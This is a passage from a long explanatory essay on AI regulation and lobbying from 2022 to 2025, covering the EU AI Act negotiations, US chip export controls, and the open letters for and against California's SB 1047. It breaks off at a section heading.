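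The threshold exempts a small company only while it stays small. The company would need a licence at about the time it became a serious competitor, or sooner if the agency lowered the threshold. Open-weight models are a harder problem, because revoking a licence works only if someone can withdraw the model, and a developer that has published its weights cannot get them back. Meta could have passed every safety test and still been unable to obey an order to take a model off the market. A regulator might reasonably conclude that such models need more checking before release, but this would favour companies that sell access to closed models, as OpenAI did.

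Altman had dropped the proposal by the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025, when he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had more competitors by then, so if it had wanted licences mainly to keep them out, it should have wanted them more. But some of the new competitors were Chinese, and an American agency could not have stopped them from training models. OpenAI would also have had to wait for its own licences. The company may have become less worried about danger, or it may have worked out how licensing would hurt its own business.

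### OpenAI's paper for European officials

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. This approach did not fit general-purpose models well, because the same model can write poems for one customer and screen job applicants for another. Lawmakers had to decide whether the developer or the company using the model should be responsible for meeting the requirements.

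In September 2022 OpenAI sent European Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper on the EU's draft AI Act. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 by itself "is not a high-risk system", although customers might use it in high-risk ways. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and made it public the following June in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

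Most of the paper deals with specific clauses. Under one draft, a developer could avoid the high-risk duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had reason to think people would misuse the system anyway. OpenAI objected that this condition would reward developers for not looking into misuse. It proposed exempting any developer that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the risk of misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The criticism was sound, but OpenAI believed it already qualified for the draft's exemption, and its rewording removed the condition that might have disqualified it.

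OpenAI also wanted to delete a clause that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text that people could mistake for human writing, arguing that the act's labelling rules were enough. It asked for permission to make safety updates without a new official assessment, provided it reversed any update that caused harm. It also wanted to keep some uses in hiring and education out of the high-risk class, such as drafting a job advertisement that a person then reviews.

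The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the clause on human-sounding text and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's aims.

It is hard to say how much OpenAI's paper achieved, because Google and Microsoft had also argued that the heaviest duties belonged with companies that put AI to high-risk uses. The US government took the companies' side in October 2022. It warned that making every general-purpose provider follow the risk-management rules would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

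Parliament still proposed some obligations for developers. It created a separate category for "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, and OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported this. Developers of these models would have had to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy. If their models generated content, they would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

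Developers then tried to weaken these duties as Parliament, the Commission and the member states negotiated the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) gives the most detailed account, though the group campaigns against corporate lobbying and chose its examples accordingly. The group counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. Microsoft, which was supporting licensing in Washington that September, asked European governments to remove references to independent experts and to exempt foundation models that were not on the market.

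Altman's two positions are easier to reconcile, since he could want licences for very powerful future models and still think that GPT-3 should not count as high-risk. But there was no bill for the American proposal, while the European Parliament was about to vote on a detailed draft of the AI Act. In May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

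### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

In autumn 2023 the most effective opposition came from two much smaller developers, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Mistral had been founded that April and had 22 employees, but one of its advisers was Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022. As a minister he had said "we need more regulation". By the summer of 2023 he held shares in Mistral and was helping to organise an open letter from 150 European companies, which warned that the act would burden foundation models with disproportionate costs. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). In its lobbying papers, the company urged the government to regulate applications rather than models.

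On 9 November, in a technical committee of the Council, which represents the member states, some governments opposed any rules on foundation models. Parliament's negotiators reportedly walked out two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the reversal to Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from national AI companies. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper. Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* summarised their proposal as "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", and Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, wrote that the act would then cover OpenAI's ChatGPT, the application, but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

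The governments reasoned that the danger lies in how people use AI. A hospital knows it is using a model to sort patients, and the developer may not. But the hospital can't inspect the training data or correct a fault in the model, and a thousand customers would each have to test for the same fault. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament who had earlier opposed classing chatbots as high-risk, rejected the joint paper. He wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament had asked for.

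The governments also wanted national champions. France hoped Mistral would produce a European ChatGPT, and German industrial companies such as SAP and Bosch had invested in Aleph Alpha. These motives did not depend on favoring OpenAI or Google, although both companies would have benefited.

### What the final act kept

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks, and Parliament approved it the following March. The negotiators rejected pure self-regulation but dropped most of what Parliament had wanted for foundation models, including checks on fundamental rights. The final *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Union, 2024) divides "general-purpose AI models" into two groups.

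All developers of such models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Article 51 of the act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Open-source models above that threshold lose their exemption.

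Corporate Europe Observatory complained that only GPT-4 met the threshold for the act's heaviest duties at the time. Mistral was left with light duties, arguably a better result than the code of conduct it had lobbied for, which would also have spared OpenAI, its strongest competitor. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final version "perfectly manageable". The advantage was unlikely to last, because the European Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, and Mistral had raised €105 million in its first weeks.

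In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had been lobbying on behalf of Microsoft, which had reportedly lobbied less itself towards the end of the talks. Nobody has shown that the deal was under way during the negotiations, and Mistral's own interests are enough to explain its lobbying. The duties on general-purpose models were to apply from August 2025, and before then companies were asking for a delay.

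### How the United States measured chips

The United States first limited exports of AI chips before ChatGPT was released. In late August 2022, the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 processors to China or Russia, and Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of sales that quarter were at risk. On 7 October, the Commerce Department published general rules for exports to China, which also covered chip-making equipment.

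A chip needed a licence under these rules if it was both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. The department measured power by what it later named total processing performance:

total processing performance = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers

The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit, which was 4,800. The H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 15,824. The A100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but 624 × 8 is also 4,992, so a seller can't lower the score by quoting a different precision. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, which the rules don't count.

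The other half of the test was a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed matters in training because developers spread a large model over thousands of chips that constantly share results. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia had to reduce only one of them. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same processing score but links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023. It kept the H100's processing score, with links slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second.

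| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Total processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China, October 2022 rules | Licence for China, October 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No |

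On 17 October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It worried that buyers would replace one banned chip with several weaker ones, so it added a measure called performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip came under the controls if its total processing performance was at least 4,800, at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. To make smuggling and resale harder, the department extended the controls to dozens more countries and to the foreign branches of companies based in China.

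Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the new thresholds. Its score is 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Dividing that score by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. The H20 has 15% of the H100's processing power, but its links are just as fast and its memory, which the formula did not count, is larger and faster. Memory speed often limits how quickly a model can answer users, so the H20 was good for inference, though poor for training. The government did not require a licence for it until April 2025.

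Nvidia broke no rule by selling these chips. Manufacturers can design chips to stay within a published numerical export limit, and officials presumably expected Nvidia to do so. They seem to have overestimated how much the slower links would bother customers.

### What the chip makers wanted

By the summer of 2023 the companies knew the department was preparing the revision. On 17 July the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, asked the government to delay new restrictions until it had studied the effect of the existing ones with industry and outside experts. It wanted any controls to be narrow, clear, consistently applied and coordinated with allies. The same day the heads of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm were in Washington to make their case to senior officials.

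The chip makers had different businesses to protect. Nvidia stood to lose sales of AI chips, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, warned that under a ban American companies would, over time, permanently lose the chance to lead in one of the world's largest markets. Intel sold far more ordinary processors than AI chips. Its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, argued that it would need fewer factories if it lost the Chinese market, at a time when the government was about to subsidise its American factories. Qualcomm made chips for phones and earned more than 60% of its revenue from customers based in China. It also held a licence, which the government could revoke, to supply Huawei, the Chinese phone and network company.

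The request for coordination with allies had merit regardless of the motive, because when only one country applies a control, customers turn to suppliers elsewhere. Delaying the rules for more study would also have allowed more months of sales. The department went ahead in October despite both requests.

### Dally's testimony

The two campaigns met once, on 12 September 2023, when Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, sat beside Brad Smith at the Senate hearing on licensing. In *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (2023), Dally wrote that "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a 'chokepoint' to AI development". He added that American chips might be the most efficient and the easiest to use, but developers abroad had other options. He concluded that rules on AI would work only if every major power took part.

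Eight days earlier Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Inflection AI, a model developer that Nvidia had invested in, had argued the opposite. Gordon (2023) quoted him calling Nvidia's processors "an incredibly practical chokepoint", which Washington could use to make the rest of the world follow its rules.

Dally was right that other chips existed and that a determined country could develop its own. But Chinese internet companies were ordering large numbers of A800s, chips that Nvidia had deliberately slowed, which they were unlikely to do if they had an equally good alternative at home. His written answers also raise doubts about the claim. Asked what an invasion of Taiwan would do to Nvidia, he replied in *Questions for the Record* (Dally, 2023) that the company would have to find other sources for "a wide range of components and services", but he did not name any. When Hawley asked which policies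 would keep America ahead in AI, Dally answered in one sentence that they should let every industry benefit from AI and keep foreign markets open to American firms.

He partly accepted licensing. He wrote in his testimony that AI services in high-risk sectors such as medicine and driving "should be subject to licensing requirements". When he spoke, he said only that they "could be", "when necessary". In both versions, the licence would apply to the use of a model. He told the senators that creating models would be hard to regulate, because people who could not build them in the United States would build them elsewhere. Smith, whose company, Microsoft, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers, had just asked for licences on the models themselves.

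Anthropic had already hinted at a different view of chips, in testimony that drew little attention at the time. In July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the same subcommittee that the United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to finished models, and keep it away from hostile actors.

### The October 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023, less than two weeks after the revised chip rules, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Part of it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the government on the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial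 Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* notes that the American reporting rules fit well with the testing duties in the EU's act, although the EU's general threshold is ten times lower.

Companies also had to report any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second, along with its location. Such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers. At full speed it would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days, though real training runs achieve perhaps half that speed or less. No publicly known model or cluster had reached these thresholds when Biden signed the order.

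These duties applied to developers and to the clusters' operators, mostly cloud providers. Chip makers had no such duties when they sold the processors. The order created no licensing agency, and the government could not use the reports to forbid a model's release, so developers faced much lighter regulation than Altman and Smith had requested.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and left the 2022 and 2023 chip controls in force.

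## 2024: the open letters for and against California's safety bill

While Congress passed nothing, the argument over rules for models moved to California, where most of the leading American developers are based. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, usually called SB 1047. Three campaign groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Few developers could ignore California, so the bill would have set what Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, called a de facto national standard. Companies, investors, professors, members of Congress and the developers' employees wrote letters about it.

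### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

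The cost condition would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its full speed. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million. If the rent fell below about $1.42, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer cover it. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing threshold, so the bill would have covered no model then on the market.

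Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that set out how the developer would test for "critical harms" and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the full version to the state's attorney general on request. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies others had downloaded.

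Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted. No harm counted if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

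Before releasing the model, the developer had to test it, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it made that judgement itself and did not need a licence. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for later violations, in addition to damages. Courts would consider the quality of the developer's protocol when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. The bill also barred developers from retaliating against employees who told the state about dangers.

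The bill also imposed duties on cloud providers that ran a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, the same threshold as in President Biden's order. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the provider had to record who the customer was, how they paid and what they wanted the compute for. It also had to assess whether they meant to train a covered model, keep its records for seven years and be able to cut the customer off. The fine for a first violation was at most $50,000, a small sum for a company that runs such a cluster.

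### What the August amendments removed

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. They would have created a Frontier Model Division to issue guidance and accredit auditors, and required executives to certify their statements under penalty of perjury. They would also have let the state seek large penalties for an inadequate safety protocol before anyone had been harmed.

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill, but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. It wanted the state to let developers write their own protocols and to punish them only if they had no protocol, lied about theirs or created an imminent catastrophic risk. It also wanted developers to share the liability for any catastrophe that a poor protocol had contributed to. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own policy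 had taken senior staff months to write, and they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

Wiener amended the bill heavily on 15 August. Most of the main changes match Anthropic's requests:

| What Anthropic asked for | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to another state agency |
| Limit enforcement before any harm | Limited most penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat, but let courts issue orders earlier |
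| Judge reasonable care partly by the quality of the protocol | Adopted |
| Remove perjury | Adopted |
| Drop the duty to publish uniform prices for compute and models | Adopted |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Kept the checks |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Kept the 72-hour limit |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Kept contractors in |

Like Anthropic, investors and business groups had opposed the perjury clause. Legislators also replaced a requirement that the protocol give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care.

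Punishing developers mainly after harm has occurred leaves them free to experiment, but it deters them least from the worst harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and the damage from a successful biological attack could easily exceed that. The annual audits partly made up for this, although developers did not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. It did not ask him to sign the bill. Anthropic thought compliance was feasible for companies like itself, which already had safety protocols, and that the bill's main benefit was requiring every large developer to adopt one and be honest about it.

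Anthropic had a commercial reason to like that arrangement, because the law would have cost it little and cost rivals without a protocol more. But the bill exempted small developers, so it would have done little to keep start-ups out. The failed request about customer checks is harder to assess. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's investors, would have had to carry out the checks. Anthropic's stated reason was that they duplicated federal requirements, but the Commerce Department had not finalised the checks on foreign customers it had proposed that January.

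### The letters against

On the day Anthropic wrote to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with them, and that differing state laws would slow innovation. It supported state laws on narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI mentioned the protocols and the new state board, it objected to California running them and did not explain what was wrong with the duties themselves. Altman had asked Congress for licences in 2023, so OpenAI's preference for federal law was not new. But the federal bill on frontier models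 that it cited as an alternative gave legal backing to the US AI Safety Institute, whose guidance was voluntary, so in practice waiting for Congress meant having no binding rules for some time.

On 2 August, before the amendments, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would burden start-ups. The firm held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers. It pointed out that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million, but raising that sum is different from spending it on computing for one model. It also named three existing models that had passed 3 × 10^25 operations, but all three had done so in their original training. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, so none of the three was a covered model.

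The firm had a better argument about the growth of training compute. It cited an estimate that compute was increasing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the largest models would go from a tenth of the threshold to the threshold in about 20 months. The bill would cover smaller companies' models later, unless falling prices kept their training costs below $100 million.

Meta and Google wrote against the bill in June, and Meta was especially worried about open-source releases. Y Combinator, which funds and trains young companies, organised a letter from more than a hundred start-ups that month. The California Chamber of Commerce led a large coalition of trade associations, and its *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that no amendment could repair the bill. On 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote, eight organisations asked Newsom to veto it, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition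 Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

Some opponents had no product to protect. Researchers and students at the University of California and two other universities signed a statement, publicised by CalChamber (2024), opposing the bill. They expected the bill to weaken the state's AI industry for "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits". Several Democrats in Congress also opposed it, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi.

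### The letters in favour

On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had signed the pause letter. Geoffrey Hinton had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, and Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard. The four professors stressed that developers would assess their own risks and would not need a government agency's permission to train or release a model. They also argued that companies that regarded the risks as science fiction should not mind being held responsible for them.

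At least 113 current and former employees of leading developers signed a 9 September letter urging Newsom to approve the bill, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. They thought it feasible for their companies to test for severe harms and add safeguards. Those who worked at OpenAI, Google and Meta publicly contradicted their employers. People who hold shares in a company rarely ask for it to face more liability, so these signatures are better evidence of sincere concern than a company's letter would be.

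Elon Musk posted on 26 August that California "should probably pass" the bill. The pause he supported in 2023 would have hardly affected his new company, xAI, but by August 2024 the company was building a cluster of about 100,000 H100s in Memphis, enough to train a covered model within weeks. The bill would have applied to xAI as well as to OpenAI. Complying would have cost little compared with the chips, so his support is only weak evidence of good motives.

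### Two letters that were not about the bill

In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute published a letter with The Elders, a group founded by Nelson Mandela and made up of former heads of government and other public figures. Signatories included the businessman Richard Branson and Charles Oppenheimer, a grandson of the physicist. They asked world leaders to take a longer view of climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. On AI, they wanted international governance but did not propose a limit on training.

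In early June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that employees were among the few people able to hold them to account. They asked companies to stop using contracts that banned criticism, to set up anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after those channels had failed.

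This letter did affect SB 1047. The Assembly privacy committee opened its June analysis by quoting the letter, and soon afterwards legislators widened the bill's protection for whistleblowers, LAist reported. The committee also quoted the pause letter at length as evidence that the risks were serious, but the bill it recommended did not include a pause.

| Date in 2024 | Who wrote | View of SB 1047 | What they asked for |
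|---|---|---|---|
| February | Future of Life Institute and The Elders | None | International action on AI and three other dangers |
| Early June | Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | None | Freedom to report risks |
| June | Meta, Google | Against | Changes or rejection |
| June | Y Combinator and start-ups | Against | Less liability for developers, protection for open models |
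| 23 July | Anthropic | Support if amended | Liability after harm instead of prior enforcement |
| 2 August | Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Reliance on existing laws |
| 7 August | Bengio and colleagues | For | Passage of the bill |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Against | Federal rules |
| 21 August | Anthropic | Benefits likely exceed costs | Restraint in enforcement |
| August | CalChamber and other associations | Against | A "no" vote in the Assembly |
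| 26 August | Elon Musk (a post) | For | Passage of the bill |
| 28 August | Chamber of Progress and seven others | Against | A veto |
| 9 September | At least 113 current and former employees of developers | For | The governor's signature |

None of these letters called for a pause. The main group still demanding one in 2024 was PauseAI, which held protests in several countries before an AI summit in Seoul that May. The prominent supporters of the 2023 letter who were active in the California debate, such as Bengio and Russell, were by then asking for tests, liability and protection for whistleblowers.

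### Why the chip makers stayed out

Nvidia, AMD and Intel appear to have taken no public position on SB 1047. The Assembly committee's June register of positions listed 19 organisations that opposed the bill and two more that opposed it unless it was amended. Neither the Semiconductor Industry Association nor any chip maker was among them. Chip makers may have had some say through the broader technology associations on the list, but an association's letter does not show which members wanted it.

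Chip makers had little reason to spend money lobbying on the bill. It imposed duties on developers, cloud providers and auditors, but none on companies that only sold processors. The Future of Life Institute had proposed in 2023 that chips should alert regulators to large training runs, but Wiener's bill had no such provision. Nvidia would have had duties only if it trained a covered model itself or rented out a large enough cluster.

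The indirect effects would have been small too. Audits and safety tests would not have cost enough to make a developer that spends over $100 million on compute buy noticeably fewer chips. Nvidia could have lost sales if the bill discouraged open-weight models, since free models help to sell chips. But Meta and Andreessen Horowitz were already arguing that the bill would do so, and the chip makers had their own fight in Washington over exports.

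### Open-weight models

The bill's critics were most convincing about open-weight models. The bill would have made a developer responsible for its own model and for many of the modified copies other people made, even though anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its safeguards.

The Assembly committee estimated how little text fine-tuning might need. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 had learned from about 13 trillion tokens (pieces of words). OpenAI had written that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth as much text. The original developer would still have been responsible for the model until someone had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the compute used to train it. The committee doubted whether any developer could guarantee a model's safety across that range of fine-tuning,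 and its solution was to let the state adjust the threshold later.

Opponents exaggerated the problem, however. CalChamber told legislators that developers would be liable for any harm from a modified model, whatever other people had done to it. But the bill required only reasonable care, and the model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm. Since June, the shutdown rule, which critics called a "kill switch", had applied only to copies under the developer's control. The final clause on fine-tuned copies was also badly drafted. Read literally, it left out copies that cost less than $10 million to make, although legislators evidently meant to include them.

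Meta would still have had to guess what a court would consider reasonable for a model that nobody could recall. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) on 19 August, members of Congress acknowledged the amendments but wrote that "substantial problems" remained. Supporters could reply that if a stranger can cheaply turn a model into an assistant for making weapons, the developer should consider that before publishing it. The bill would have made developers more cautious about releasing open weights than about selling access. Whether that was a flaw depends on how dangerous the models were. The committee thought GPT-4 was possibly, but not probably, capable of causing a critical harm.

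### Would companies have left California?

OpenAI repeated a warning by Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. A consultancy went further and predicted that much of the state's AI industry would close or move, according to CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024).

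Bengio and colleagues answered that moving would not help, because the law would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, arguing that states generally cannot regulate conduct outside their borders, so developers could escape the law by leaving. It also complained that the bill did not require any connection to California, which suggests the law would have reached far beyond the state. A court might have had to settle this, but developers could not have counted on escaping the law by moving.

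The more realistic threat was that developers would withhold products from California. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta had just announced they would keep some AI products out of the European Union because of its rules. But California has the world's fifth-largest economy, and the bill mostly required large developers to do what they had already promised. Senator Scott Wiener's office described it as putting the companies' own voluntary commitments into law. A developer seems unlikely to have given up such a market to avoid publishing a protocol it had already written, though the added liability might have made it delay some releases.

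### Models or uses?

Business groups wanted the law to regulate how people use AI. CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommended banning certain applications and punishing "bad actors" instead of regulating development. IBM had made much the same argument to the US Senate in 2023, and OpenAI had used a version of it in Brussels. CalChamber compared a model to an engine and said the engine's maker should not have to guarantee that nobody will build a dangerous car around it.

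In its July letter, Anthropic had rejected a similar comparison, between AI models and laptops. It argued that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer is not to blame because it could not have prevented this, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

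This argument seems stronger for the harms the bill covered, because punishing the user does little to stop someone willing to kill thousands of people. The Chamber's approach makes more sense for everyday harms such as fraud or discrimination, where the victim can sue and a fine may deter the next offender, but the bill did not try to deal with those.

CalChamber also made a stronger complaint, that the bill measured danger by computing power and cost. A small, efficient model trained on the wrong data could be more dangerous than a large one, and the bill would have ignored it. But the same measure spared small developers. A test based only on dangerous abilities would have forced many of them to prove that their models were harmless.

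### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it was not based on empirical evidence. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

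In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these criticisms while there was still time to change it. Newsom's point about the risk from small models is fair, but the obvious remedy is to cover more developers, which start-ups and their investors had been fighting to prevent.

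The sponsors blamed the influence of the technology industry. Its lobbying was intense, and the opposition of Pelosi and other senior Democrats gave Newsom political cover. But in May, before most of these letters appeared, he had warned that California could harm itself if it chose to "over-regulate" AI. He also signed 17 other AI bills that season, on subjects such as deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated content, according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*. Most of those bills dealt with particular uses of AI, the approach the business groups preferred.

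After the veto, Newsom convened academics and other experts, whose advice shaped SB 53, a narrower 2025 law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the 2024 bill. This was harsher than the assessment it had sent Newsom while he was deciding whether to sign that bill.

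## January to August 2025: export limits divide Nvidia and Anthropic

Chip makers had stayed out of the fight over California's bill, but within four months of Newsom's veto they faced new federal export limits. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the broadest export rule the United States had yet written for AI chips. Over the next eight months, the government tightened the controls and then loosened them. Anthropic became the best-known corporate supporter of chip controls during this period, and Nvidia became their best-known opponent.

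### The AI Diffusion Rule

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 covered China and several dozen other countries. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), but exempted many buyers. Officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through third countries. They also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", a White House phrase quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*.

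The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, France and Japan, could buy chips freely. Adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could buy none. About 120 other countries could buy a limited number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that this last group included Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel.

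Each capped country could import chips with a total processing performance of 790 million by the end of 2027, the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million, needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

Cloud providers could build beyond the caps if the Commerce Department approved their security. An American provider with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States, and could put no more than a quarter outside the allied countries and no more than 7% in any one capped country. A provider with a million H100s could have placed 70,000 in Poland, more than Poland's whole cap, while one with 100,000 could have placed only 7,000 there. A Polish cloud company would have had to compete for chips under the cap or seek a separate approval. The largest American providers therefore had an advantage over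 both local companies and smaller American providers.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not open weights. Companies had 120 days to comply with most of it, according to BIS (2025), the Commerce Department bureau that wrote it. This gave the Trump administration until 15 May to change the rule.

### How companies reacted

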